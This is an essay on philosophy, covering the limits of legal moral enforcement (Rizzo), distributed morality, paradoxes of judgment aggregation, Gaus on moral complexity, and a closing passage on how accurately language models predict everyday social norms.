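In *The Problem of Moral Dirigisme* (2005), the economist Mario Rizzo applies Hayek's argument to attempts to use the law to make people act morally, which he calls moral dirigisme. He argues that even if everyone in a society accepted the same moral framework and the state knew it, the state still couldn't tell which acts are right.

Rizzo argues that people choose between particular acts, not between honesty and kindness in general. To apply a principle to an act, they need facts about the situation, other people's expectations and their own other commitments. Many of these facts are short-lived, and outsiders often can't verify them. The state, he says, therefore has to forbid or require, whatever the other circumstances, things that police and courts can check. He concludes that people who obey such a law act rightly only by chance.

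The last step is too strong. A rule that gives the right answer in nine cases out of ten doesn't do so by chance, even if no outsider can tell which cases it gets wrong.

Rizzo distinguishes local knowledge, which people have because of where they are or what they do, from personal knowledge of their own motives and resources. People can hold either kind explicitly or tacitly. Tacit knowledge can't be put into statements, so it passes from one person to another only indirectly, if at all. A woman may correctly sense that a poor friend would use a loan to get back on his feet without being able to say how she knows.

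Rizzo's examples include a vagrancy law in Jacksonville, Florida, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 1972. It applied to "habitual loafers", to people who strolled around without a lawful purpose, and to people able to work who habitually lived on their wives' earnings. A man strolling at night might be an insomniac trying to get tired. A man who lives on his wife's earnings might be a respected member of the community with a rich wife. A police officer could see the behavior the law described but not the facts that determined whether the man was doing anything wrong.

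### Utilitarian, Kantian and natural-law cases

Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Rizzo observes that a drug does more good during a flu outbreak, and more good to somebody in poor health. Suppose a village pharmacist has one course of a flu drug left and two customers who want it. The health ministry's rule is to treat the older one first. The pharmacist knows that the older customer, a man of 80, swims every morning, and that the younger, a woman of 55, has bad lungs and looks after her mother. Both the ministry and the pharmacist want to do the most good, but only the pharmacist knows enough to see that the woman should get the drug.

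Rule utilitarians seem to avoid this difficulty, since they judge an act by whether it follows a rule with good consequences overall. Rizzo replies that they also have to look for better rules, which contain exceptions for particular circumstances. If the pharmacist breaks the ministry's rule, the ministry can't easily tell whether she has found a good exception or is doing a favour for a friend.

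For followers of Immanuel Kant, lying is wrong because it fails to respect people as rational agents, not because of the harm it does. Judging whether someone has lied still requires knowledge of the circumstances, because whether a statement deceives anyone depends on what the listener expects. Suppose a guest who was bored all evening tells her host that she had a lovely time. If he takes this as a way of saying thank you, she hasn't deceived him. If he is thinking of hiring the same band for his wedding and wants her honest opinion, the same words are a lie. Rizzo contrasts the host with police officers who ask where some escaped convicts are and expect a literal answer. A law against lying to hosts would have to treat the guest the same way whatever her host expected.

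In natural-law ethics, acts are right or wrong according to how they relate to the goods that make a human life flourish, such as health, knowledge and friendship. Its general principles don't change, but applying them takes practical judgement, and Rizzo stresses that no algorithm leads from the principles and the facts to a single answer. Returning property to its owner is normally virtuous, but not if the property is guns and the person returning them knows the owner will use them for evil. A neighbour who heard the owner threaten his brother-in-law last night should keep the guns locked up, but would have every reason to return them if he hadn't heard the threat.

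### Justice, rescue and absolute prohibitions

Rizzo makes an exception for justice, by which he means the rules that protect people's lives, property and contracts. These rules are designed so that most circumstances don't matter. A court deciding whether somebody broke a contract mostly doesn't ask about the parties' character or whether the price was good. Outsiders can find out the few facts that do matter, so the state can compel people to be just.

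However, the case of the guns shows that justice can depend on local knowledge too. Rizzo follows the philosopher David Hume in saying that justice requires people to return property even to a miser or a bigot. If it also requires them to return guns to a man who plans a murder, then enforcing justice sometimes forces people to do wrong. If it doesn't, the rule has an exception that only a neighbour may be able to apply. The few facts that justice depends on aren't always public either. A judge who wanted to hold Ana and Ben to their father's promise could ignore the baker's loan, but would still have to learn of the promise from Ana.

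Rizzo says only that justice is less sensitive to circumstances than other virtues are. If the difference is one of degree, the exception should also cover other duties that depend on a few visible facts. Rizzo admits that the knowledge problem is weak for at least one of them, the duty to rescue. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pool knows what the child needs and can often help with little trouble. Rizzo still opposes a legal duty to rescue, arguing that most people would help anyway and that a narrow duty might gradually expand to cases where lawmakers lack the facts they need.

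Moral absolutes are a harder challenge, because if some acts are always wrong, the state can forbid them without knowing the circumstances. Rizzo replies that absolutists forbid acts, not physical movements, and that an act depends partly on its intention. Some Catholic thinkers hold that sterilization is always wrong, yet they allow a surgeon to remove a woman's uterus if the intention is to stop a cancer from spreading rather than to sterilize her. Rizzo also describes a woman who remarries after the army presumes her husband dead and then hears rumours that he is alive. Knowing that adultery is forbidden doesn't help her decide how much to trust the rumours.

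Rizzo argues that this reply also applies to people who accept absolute rules on faith, because commands such as "be honest" and "be kind" can still conflict in a particular case, and because people often don't accept such rules without reservation. In surveys he cites, 61% of American Catholics disagreed with their church's teaching on contraception.

His reply works better for some absolute rules than for others. A doctor may have to ask a patient why she wants an operation, but someone who walks in on guards torturing a prisoner needs to know almost nothing else to see that they are breaking the rule.

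### What a copy of the rules would leave out

Rizzo writes about the state, but his argument also applies to an individual who has learnt society's general rules perfectly. Suppose a new nurse arrives on the cancer ward having memorized the privacy guidance, her profession's code and all the hospital's customs. When the brother stops her in the corridor, she knows she may tell him what he needs to know to care for his sister, provided his sister doesn't object. But she doesn't know that he will be giving his sister her tablets, or that his sister changed the subject when somebody mentioned him, so she can't work out what the rules allow her to tell him.

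Neither the majority model nor the practised rules contain these facts. The pooled model does, but only because it includes what the other nurse knows, and some of that will be out of date by evening. So although each nurse lacks most of what society knows, she has just seen things that the rest of society doesn't know about.

### Harm that no one on the spot can see

The legal philosophers John Finnis and Robert George defend moral legislation as a way to protect a society's "moral ecology", an environment in which people who want to act well meet fewer temptations and bad examples. This defence doesn't depend on improving the people whom the law coerces. Rizzo replies that lawmakers would first have to know which acts are immoral, and that this depends on circumstances they don't know. If they forbade acts that were right for some people, the law itself would set a bad example.

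This reply assumes that an act can damage the environment only if it is wrong in itself. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), the philosopher Luciano Floridi gives reason to doubt this. He argues that people's actions can combine much as their knowledge does in distributed knowledge. In what he calls distributed morality, many acts that are each morally neutral, or at least negligible, together do something good or bad. He judges the acts by their effects on people and their surroundings, not by anyone's intentions.

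Floridi supposes that an act's effects have to reach some threshold before they count morally. Below it, the possible good or harm doesn't happen. Some small acts of charity do no good, for example, and one driver can speed on a motorway without hurting anyone. But if enough drivers speed, there will be a crash.

One of his examples is a credit card from the Co-operative Bank in Britain. For every £100 a customer spent with the card, the bank gave 25p to a charity, so someone who bought £40 of groceries raised 10p. Between 1994 and 2007, the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million. The bank also paid £15 for each new account, along with some smaller sums, but if all the money had come from shopping, raising it would have taken 30 million of these £40 purchases.

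The card is an imperfect example of neutral acts doing good together, because customers could choose it to help Oxfam. Every 10p also does a little good whether or not anyone else uses the card, so the total is just the sum of many small gifts. Neutral acts are easier to find where harm begins only above some limit. Floridi mentions the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each using it a little too much, but he doesn't work through an example.

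Suppose 1,000 households live around a lake that can absorb 10 kilograms of phosphate a week. Each household's laundry releases 12 grams a week, so the total is 12 kilograms, and the fish are dying. If one household stopped washing clothes, the total would fall to 11.988 kilograms and the fish would die anyway. Every household can truthfully say that its own laundry makes no difference. To save the fish, 167 households would have to stop.

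No household can discover the problem by examining its own laundry. This holds even if, as one could object, acts that together kill the fish can't all be neutral, and each household is responsible for a thousandth of the damage. Someone has to add up the phosphate and know how much the lake can absorb. The villagers might vote unanimously that ordinary laundry is permissible, and a person who copied their verdict exactly would be mistaken too.

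Moral ecologists could use the same reasoning to argue that one person's gambling does no harm, but that a town where thousands gamble becomes a harder place to save money or raise children. Rizzo's appeal to individual circumstances wouldn't answer that argument. But moral ecologists would need evidence that the town changes in this way, just as the villagers need measurements of the lake.

### Ethics without prices

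Even after the villagers have measured the lake, they don't know who should wash less. One family has a new baby, while another could easily wait longer to wash its sheets. A charge on detergent would combine the council's knowledge of the lake with each family's knowledge of its own laundry. The council would set the charge, and each family would decide how much to wash.

Most moral questions have nothing that works like this charge. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, but he relied on prices to inform that person about conditions elsewhere. Rizzo, who calls his own comparison with markets a rough analogy, also leaves decisions to the person on the spot but has no equivalent of prices. Praise and blame convey some information, but much less than prices do. A man whose neighbours frown at him learns that something is wrong, but not how serious it is, and two neighbours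 may be frowning for opposite reasons. He also can't add up the frowns to get a figure to compare with the benefit of what he is doing.

Rizzo describes how people coordinate without prices. A host and a guest learn what each expects the other to mean, and relatives or colleagues often know enough about a person's situation to put useful pressure on him. This can work at a dinner party or in an office, but the 1,000 households by the lake don't know one another well enough for it to work there.

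Individuals may also lack knowledge that authorities have. Rizzo argues that smoking could be prudent for some people, because there is evidence that it improves concentration and a writer might reasonably accept some risk to her health to write better. The writer can notice that she works better after a cigarette, but not that her risk of lung cancer is rising, because that link became clear only when researchers compared large numbers of people. Similarly, a nurse in China who had discussed bad news mostly with relatives might conclude that patients rarely want to hear it, although most of the patients in the meta-analysis did. Rizzo could answer that authorities should publish their statistics and let people decide. That is a reason to prefer warnings to bans, but the person on the spot would still need to learn something from the authorities first.

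### The bias of the person on the spot

People who know a situation best often have something to gain from it. Ana and Ben know more about the baker than any judge does, but they would collect the higher rent if they decided that their father's promise didn't bind them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a general rule gives the right answer in 85% of cases. People who decide for themselves are right in 95% of cases where they have nothing at stake, but in only 60% of cases where they stand to gain. Their own judgement is then better than the rule only if they stand to gain in fewer than about 29% of cases. Local knowledge can therefore justify leaving a decision to a nurse who gains nothing from it, without justifying the same freedom for a landlord who often stands to gain.

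The economist Steven Shavell, whose work Rizzo discusses, treats knowledge as one of several considerations in comparing law with morality as ways of controlling conduct. Others include how much a wrongdoer gains and how much other people lose. Rizzo treats adequate local knowledge as a precondition for enforcing morality through law at all. Shavell's approach seems better, because a rule that ignores some relevant facts can still do less damage than a well-informed person with a motive to cheat.

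Shavell also argues, with Louis Kaplow, that moral rules must be simple enough for other people to enforce, and so shouldn't depend on facts that only the actor knows. Rizzo answers that spouses, friends and co-workers do most of the enforcing, and that they know many of these facts. Shavell adds that children would struggle to learn a rule against lying that had many exceptions. Rizzo replies that children learn complicated grammars at a very young age. But even people who can learn an exception may abuse it. If a rule excuses anyone with a certain private reason, people without that reason can claim to have it, much as Erika can overstate what her piano is worth to her.

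### What better records could change

Better records and faster computers would weaken some parts of the knowledge problem more than others. A ministry that receives a report on every pile of coal doesn't have to lump the piles together, and it can update its figures every hour. The drawback of statistics that Hayek described in 1945 would then matter less, at least for things people can measure and have thought to measure. Sensors in the lake could also warn the villagers before the fish began to die.

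But a record contains only what a person or machine put into it. The nurse may not realize that it matters how the patient changed the subject until the brother asks his question, and then she has to answer him herself. More data can also make the incentive problem worse. If the village used a database to decide which families had to wash less, every family would have a reason to report a baby.

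## Why a majority's moral judgements can be impossible for one person to hold

A majority's judgements can contradict each other even when no member's do. One person might therefore be unable to agree with the majority on every question, even if she had unlimited memory and knew everything that the other members of her society knew.

### Three trustees and a promise

Carla, Dev and Edith are the trustees of a village hall. Their former chairman promised a band that it could rehearse there every Thursday for a year, but a neighbour has since come home from hospital and needs quiet. The trustees have to judge whether the promise was binding (p), whether they can keep it without serious harm (q), and whether they must keep it (r). All three accept that r is true if and only if p and q are both true.

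Carla answers yes to every question. Dev agrees that the promise was binding but thinks the noise would make the neighbour ill again. Edith thinks the neighbour would hardly hear the band but believes the chairman had no authority to promise anything.

| | Was the promise binding? (p) | Can they keep it without serious harm? (q) | Must they keep it? (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
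| Dev | Yes | No | No |
| Edith | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the trustees has made a mistake in reasoning. But nobody can consistently accept the majority model, because it contains p, q, the principle that r is true exactly when p and q both are, and the denial of r.

Carla disagrees with the majority only on r, Dev only on q and Edith only on p. A consistent person can agree with the majority on at most three of the four judgements, so their verdicts can come fairly close to this majority model but can't fully match it.

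The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit called it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that must decide several connected questions. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss of pay. One worker doubts the danger, another doubts the guard and the third can't afford the loss. Each premise therefore has the support of two workers, but all three reject the sacrifice.

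The problem can also arise in a large group. Suppose 60% of a society accept p, 60% accept q, and whether someone accepts one is unrelated to whether they accept the other. Only 36% then accept both, so a majority accepts each premise but rejects r. If 75% accepted each premise, about 56% would accept both and the contradiction would disappear. The threshold is about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half. With ten premises instead of two, it rises to about 93%. In practice, people who accept one premise are often more likely to accept another, which makes contradictions rarer than in this calculation.

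A society may not notice that its majority views conflict, because people rarely consider all the connected questions at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When they vote in September on whether to cut other spending, their earlier votes limit what they can consistently decide. Public opinion about right and wrong builds up in a similar way over decades, and nobody is responsible for checking that it is consistent.

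### List and Pettit's theorem

The trustees could try to avoid the contradiction by combining their views with a method other than majority voting. But List and Pettit proved that when the questions include whether each of two independent propositions is true and whether both are, no method can meet all of the following conditions.

- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.
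- Anonymity: it makes no difference which members hold which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgements are also complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The trustees' case shows why. Carla and Dev accept p, Carla and Edith accept q, and Dev and Edith accept that p and q are not both true. Each of these three propositions has two supporters, so under anonymity and systematicity the group must either accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has to accept that p and q are both true, because its judgements must be complete. It then has to accept p, which it has rejected.

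For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add pairs of people whose judgements cancel out, one accepting both p and q and the other accepting neither. For groups with an even number, they construct a case in which the group ties over whether p and q are both true.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, since a group might reasonably require a larger majority for some propositions than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports a later theorem by Dietrich and List that allows for this. They require only that the group's judgement on each proposition depend solely on the members' judgements on it, and that the group accept whatever everyone accepts. If the questions are connected closely enough, as the trustees' are, the only methods that guarantee rational results are dictatorships, which always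 copy the judgements of one particular member. The economist Kenneth Arrow's parallel theorem on combining people's rankings of three or more options follows from theirs.

### What it costs to avoid the contradiction

The trustees could vote on the premises and work out the conclusion from the results. They would then have to let the band rehearse, although two of the three think they needn't. If the workers used the same method, they would have to give up their pay rise, although none of them wants to. According to *When Do Groups Know*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, some philosophers argue that groups have minds of their own because a group can have an attitude that none of its members has. Whether or not they are right, no worker would share the company's view that the workers should give up the rise.

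People also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Dev might be more certain that it would be wrong to keep a sick man awake than of any theory about chairmen's promises, so he might start from the verdict and adjust his view of the promise to fit. Many people reason about ethics this way, rejecting a principle because it gives an answer they can't accept.

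If the trustees voted only on the conclusion, they would turn the band away, but with no agreed reason, since Dev and Edith reject each other's reasons. If the band then offered to rehearse without drums, Dev would probably change his mind and Edith wouldn't, so the vote would go the other way. Someone who knew only the original verdict could not have predicted this.

A third way out is to give up universal domain and consider only societies whose members' views follow a certain pattern. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (2002), List proved that majority voting gives consistent results if the members' views show what he calls unidimensional alignment. This means the members can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the person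 in the middle agrees with the majority on every proposition, so at least one member's judgements match the whole majority model.

The trustees can't line up in this way. Edith is alone in rejecting p, Dev is alone in rejecting q, and Carla is alone in accepting r. Each of them would therefore have to stand at an end of the line, but a line has only two ends.

People's views may happen to fall along a single line on some topics, for example if those who are strict about one kind of promise are strict about all of them. Discussion might also bring people's views closer together, though List and Pettit note that researchers disagree about whether it does. A society that needed everyone's views to fall along a single line would have to persuade or exclude anyone whose views didn't, and the same line would have to fit every moral question.

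Groups can also leave some questions undecided. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k propositions can't contradict itself if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the trustees' three questions, this means more than two thirds, so all three trustees would have to agree. For 100 questions, it means more than 99% of the members.

This threshold guarantees consistency because fewer than 1/k of the members reject any one of the accepted propositions. Even if nobody rejected more than one, those who rejected something would make up less than the whole group, so somebody must accept them all. A person could match a society's view of this kind, but that view would leave out every question on which more than a few people disagreed.

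### Degrees of confidence

List and Pettit's theorem is about yes-or-no judgements. People are often less certain than that, and uncertainty can remove the contradiction.

In the trustees' case, two thirds accept p, two thirds accept q and one third accept r. A newcomer who thought each trustee equally likely to be the one who is right about everything could use these averages as her degrees of confidence. She would be 67% sure that the promise was binding, 67% sure that keeping it would do no serious harm, and 33% sure that the trustees must keep it. These figures are consistent because she thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that both premises are true. The same reasoning works for any number of people, provided that each person's views are consistent. So one person can hold a society's average verdicts as degrees of confidence even when nobody can consistently hold its majority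 model.

The newcomer also leans towards the majority's answer on every question. Whether she may go further and believe p, q and the denial of r outright depends on whether a reasonable person's beliefs must be consistent. Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, link this question to the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, as nearly all books do. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet they seem reasonable. Briggs and colleagues propose a requirement weaker than consistency, which avoids the standard version of the doctrinal paradox. Fitelson (2013), a co-author, reports in a summary of a talk on this work that they have also proved that more complex versions can arise even under the weaker requirement.

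Someone who took this way out would have to give up an ordinary kind of reasoning. She would believe that the promise was binding, that keeping it would do no serious harm, and that if both were true the trustees must keep it, but she couldn't conclude that they must. This may be tolerable for an author who suspects an unknown mistake among thousands of statements, but it is harder to accept when there are only two premises and the band needs an answer.

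In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden rejects the assumption that a group's beliefs should be a function of its members' beliefs. He thinks a group's beliefs should depend on the reasons the group has, such as its evidence. The trustees would then look at the chairman's powers and measure the noise instead of counting votes. This may be good advice about what a group ought to believe, but it doesn't make the trustees' actual majority judgements any easier for one person to hold.

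A society may not need consistent views. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern agree with the philosopher David Christensen that one person's degrees of confidence don't generally have to fit with another's. They suggest that arguments for coherence apply when people share something they value and can coordinate their actions to get it. The trustees have a reason to sort out their differences because they have one hall and must give the band one answer, but a retired teacher and a fisherman at opposite ends of the country may have very little reason to.

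### A million moral perspectives

The trustees disagree about two premises but accept the same principle. Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, argues that people in a free society differ in many more ways. Gaus, a political philosopher, describes a person's moral perspective as having six elements:

1. the values, principles and other standards by which the person judges;
2. a method for arriving at these standards and changing them;
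3. categories that pick out which features of the world matter morally;
4. the options the person considers in a given situation;
5. predictive models of what kind of society each option would lead to;
6. a way of using the standards, categories, options and predictions to rank the resulting societies.

The last of these may be only an intuition or a guess. Gaus uses the model to show that people can share their basic values and still reach different verdicts, though he doesn't claim that every moral view fits it perfectly. For example, many opponents of abortion believe that an embryo has a soul, while many defenders of abortion rights use a conception of a person that excludes souls. Gaus thinks they would disagree even if they accepted the same standards, because they would be applying them to different things.

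Gaus supposes that there are ten reasonable positions on each of a perspective's six elements, and that every combination of them is also reasonable. There are then 10⁶, or 1,000,000, reasonable perspectives. If everyone agreed on standards, 100,000 would remain. If the method for changing the standards were also left out, there would still be 10,000. Gaus directs this calculation at followers of the philosopher John Rawls, who hope that reasonable views about justice form a small family.

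Gaus's examples give a reason to doubt the figure of a million perspectives. He observes that someone who sees a problem as a matter of exchange for mutual benefit will tend to use economic models to predict what will happen, while someone who sees it as a matter of power and domination may prefer sociological models. In that case, people's categories partly determine their predictions. If categories determined predictions completely, there would be only 100,000 perspectives, and if a person's standards determined all the other elements, there would be only ten. The calculation also assumes ten positions per element, so it shows how quickly small differences can multiply but not how many perspectives any real society contains.

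Even a million perspectives would not be hard to store, because they are combinations of only 60 positions. It would be much harder to predict how people with such different perspectives would respond to one another.

### Predicting what a rule will do

Gaus asks how one member of a diverse society, Betty, could judge whether a moral rule is just. She has to consider what life would be like if people followed it, but rules usually leave people a lot of freedom in how to comply. His example is a rule against using religious arguments in political debates about basic justice. In one society, religious people obey it but withdraw from politics because they can't mention what matters most to them. In another, they obey it and remain politically active. In a third, secular people take the rule as proof that religious arguments are worthless and become more contemptuous of believers. Everyone complies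 in all three societies, but people relate to one another very differently in each.

Rules also affect one another. A heavy penalty for theft may be more or less just depending on whether another rule requires people to help those in need. Gaus notes that when the United States banned alcohol, many people became more sceptical of the police and less suspicious of organized crime. Betty could hardly have predicted this from the ban alone. She could look for groups of rules that work independently of the rest, but she would have to discover them by observation, and they might change.

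This is why Gaus calls the morality of a free society complex in a technical sense. According to Vallier's *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, such a system has many different parts that follow rules and react to each other's behaviour. Their behaviour also changes the rules, but they don't depend on each other so heavily that the system becomes chaotic. The overall moral order is then emergent, meaning that nobody could deduce it by studying each rule separately. Similarly, a driver couldn't work out where tomorrow's traffic jams will be by memorizing the highway code.

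Gaus concludes that Betty can make only tentative judgements about single rules and has to keep revising them as other people react. He is more pessimistic about whole sets of institutions. Betty may be able to tell that some would be dysfunctional, but she can't usefully predict the justice of the others. She also can't choose the kind of society she wants and work backwards to the rules that would produce it, because the same rules can lead to different results and different rules can lead to the same result. Even a society that differed from her ideal in only one rule might be much less just.

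The argument is more convincing for untried rules than for familiar ones. People in a country that has banned child labour for a century can look at the results rather than predict them from scratch, although they may disagree about what else contributed. Gaus's three societies are imaginary, so they show that the same rule could have very different effects, but not how often it does. Consequences also need not decide every case, even if every sensible moral view takes account of them, as Gaus argues. Betty, for example, can conclude that a rule permitting torture for fun is unjust without a model of society.

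Gaus thinks people can learn some general principles about complex moral systems, as Hayek thought they could about the brain. He favours rules that mostly prohibit acts instead of listing what people may do, because people can then try new ways of living without first finding a rule that allows them.

### Sharing rules without sharing reasons

People who disagree deeply about morality can still agree on many basic rules, and Gaus says his million perspectives don't rule this out. American Democrats and Republicans, for example, share many rules about property and bodily integrity. Gaus says his own neighbourhood has about as many hybrid cars as pickup trucks and still has an active neighbourhood association.

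He explains this with a simple game, which we can apply to a hospital ward. Alf thinks nurses should always speak to the patient before the relatives, and Betty thinks they should speak to the relatives first. Each would most like everyone to follow his or her own rule. But both would rather everyone followed the other's rule than have each nurse do something different, which would confuse families and leave nurses blaming each other. If the ward settles on Alf's rule, Betty has no reason to break it on her own, although she still thinks hers is better. She can therefore follow the ward's rule without sharing the moral judgement behind it.

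This works only if people care enough about having a common rule and can tolerate the one they get. Someone who regards abortion as murder may prefer to act on her own judgement whatever others do. In Gaus's simulations, people with diverse and sometimes polarized views often converge on common rules, but he accepts that deep polarization can prevent this.

When agreement on basic rules is wide enough, one person can accept all of them. Suppose a society has 20 basic rules and 96% of its members accept each one. At most 20 × 4% = 80% of the members reject at least one rule, so at least 20% accept them all. If some members reject several rules, more than 20% accept them all. If only 60% accepted each rule, possibly no one would accept them all.

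### Recording a disagreement and taking part in it

The pooled model can contain contradictory judgements, but with enough memory, one person could still know every member's judgement on every question without contradicting herself. For example, she can consistently believe that Carla thinks the promise was binding and that Edith thinks it wasn't, but not that the promise was both binding and not binding.

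The contradiction appears when someone ignores who said what and tries to believe all of it. Computer scientists face this problem when they combine databases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with four medical experts assessing vaccines for people over 65. Two say that vaccines A and B are effective. Another says that D is effective but A isn't. The last says that A is effective, and that if B is effective then so is C. Together, their statements imply that C is effective, which none of the four has said, and that A both is and isn't effective.

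One way to combine the statements is to keep as many as possible without contradiction. This produces two equally large collections, one including the statement that A is effective and the other the statement that it isn't, and the method provides no way to choose between them. Three of the four experts think A is effective, but the method doesn't take into account who made each statement or how many agreed. Other methods do count how many experts agree, and would accept the majority's view of A.

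People can also represent their own society's majority model accurately without sharing it. An anthropologist could correctly report that most trustees think the promise was binding, that most think keeping it would do no serious harm, and that most think they needn't keep it. Suppose she then moved to the village and took Carla's place as a trustee. Dev and Edith would both vote to turn the band away but disagree about why, and she would have to decide for herself whether the promise was binding and how much harm the noise would do.

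## How closely people and language models predict shared norms

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues measured how far 555 Americans' individual judgements of everyday manners were from their society's average. They also tested language models, computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text. The best model came closer to the average than any of the 555 people.

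### 555 people and 555 cases

The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as arguing, belching and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a church, an elevator and a job interview, to make 555 cases. It also had 555 participants, who signed up in January 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The researchers aimed for a balance of genders, ages, political views and levels of education. Each participant rated 50 randomly selected cases on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per case.

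The language models instead had to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give, using up to two decimal places. Strimling and colleagues asked each model about every case five times and averaged its answers. They then calculated the mean error for each person and each model, which is the average distance from the participants' average ratings.

| Language model | Company | Mean error (points) | Share of people it beat | Share it beat with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
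|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because people could only answer in whole numbers. Someone who knew the average was 4.5 would have had to answer 4 or 5. Rounding made little difference, and GPT-4.5 still beat all but two people.

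GPT-4.5 had the smallest error, but GPT-5's estimates accounted for more of the variation in people's ratings between cases (91%, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4). A language model can do better on one measure and worse on the other because the percentage ignores consistent errors, just as an examiner who marks every essay two grades too low can still rank the essays perfectly.

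### Why one person rarely hits the average

The standard error of an average measures how much it would typically change if someone repeated the survey with different people. Its median in this survey was 0.32 points. A standard error equals the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread, divided by the square root of the number of ratings. In a typical case, the standard deviation was therefore about

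0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person's average distance from the mean is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 1.6 points, which is more than twice GPT-4.5's error. This estimate fits the percentages in the table, which imply that only 22 of the 555 people had a mean error below 0.95. It may be slightly too low, because 555 people who each rate 50 cases should produce 50 ratings per case, not 40. With 50 ratings, the average distance would be 1.8 points.

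Suppose four people rate singing on a bus at 1, 3, 6 and 8. The average is 4.5, but nobody is within a point of it, and the ratings are 2.5 points away on average. One of the four may hate noise and another may sing in a choir. Averaging 40 people's ratings mostly cancels out such differences, but each person's own rating still fully reflects their tastes. Someone would need almost no unusual tastes or experiences to match the average consistently.

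A small group would do much better. The average of n randomly chosen people should lie about

1.6 × √(1/n + 1/40)

points from the survey's average, where 1/40 allows for the fact that the survey is itself only a sample. For four people this comes to 0.84, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, and for seven people it comes to 0.66, slightly better than GPT-4.5. So a language model that beats every individual may be only about as accurate as a committee of seven. The experiments in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* apply the same kind of comparison to GPT-4's judgements about English words, such as how concrete a word is. They call the size of the group the "number needed to beat".

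Some people seem to be closer to the average than others. If every rating were a random draw around the mean, about 95% of people would have a mean error between 1.3 and 1.9 points over their 50 cases, and almost nobody would have one below 0.95. But 22 people did have a mean error below 0.95. Their views were probably more typical than most people's, unless they happened to get unusually clear cases.

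People also agree more than these distances suggest if we ask only whether they approve. If a rating of 5 or more counts as approval and the standard deviation is 2 points, about 89% of people approve when the average rating is 7, and about 69% when it is 5.5. Someone can therefore agree with the majority in most clear cases even though their rating almost never equals the average.

### Mistakes that language models share

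The table shows GPT-4.5's ten largest errors and the other language models' errors in the same cases. A minus sign means the estimate was too low.

| Case | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | 1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 3.22 | 1.14 | 3.30 | 1.97 |
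| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 3.19 | 2.22 | −1.20 | 3.07 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.15 | 2.88 | 1.99 | 2.70 | 1.07 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | 2.46 | 2.89 | 1.46 | 1.96 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | 2.44 | 2.51 | −3.69 | 3.06 |

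Strimling and colleagues offer some explanations, which they admit are speculative. People who rated reading in church may have been thinking of hymns and prayers, while the language models treated it as reading a book during the service. Mumbling sounds rude, but it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Films and novels may make kissing in a cinema seem more acceptable than people sitting nearby find it. The first explanation concerns what a phrase means, so a language model could make that mistake even if it represented the norm correctly.

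The other three language models made 30 errors in the table, 24 of them in the same direction as GPT-4.5's. Across all 555 cases, Strimling and colleagues found that the correlation between two language models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Perhaps 0.1 of this correlation comes from the survey itself, because if the 40 people who rated a case happened to be unusually strict, every language model would appear too lenient on that case.

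Because language models' errors are correlated, someone who checks one model's advice on manners with another will often get the same mistake again. Averaging four equally accurate models would halve the typical error if their errors were unrelated, but with the average correlation of 0.49 found here, it would reduce the error by only about a fifth.

### From manners to morals

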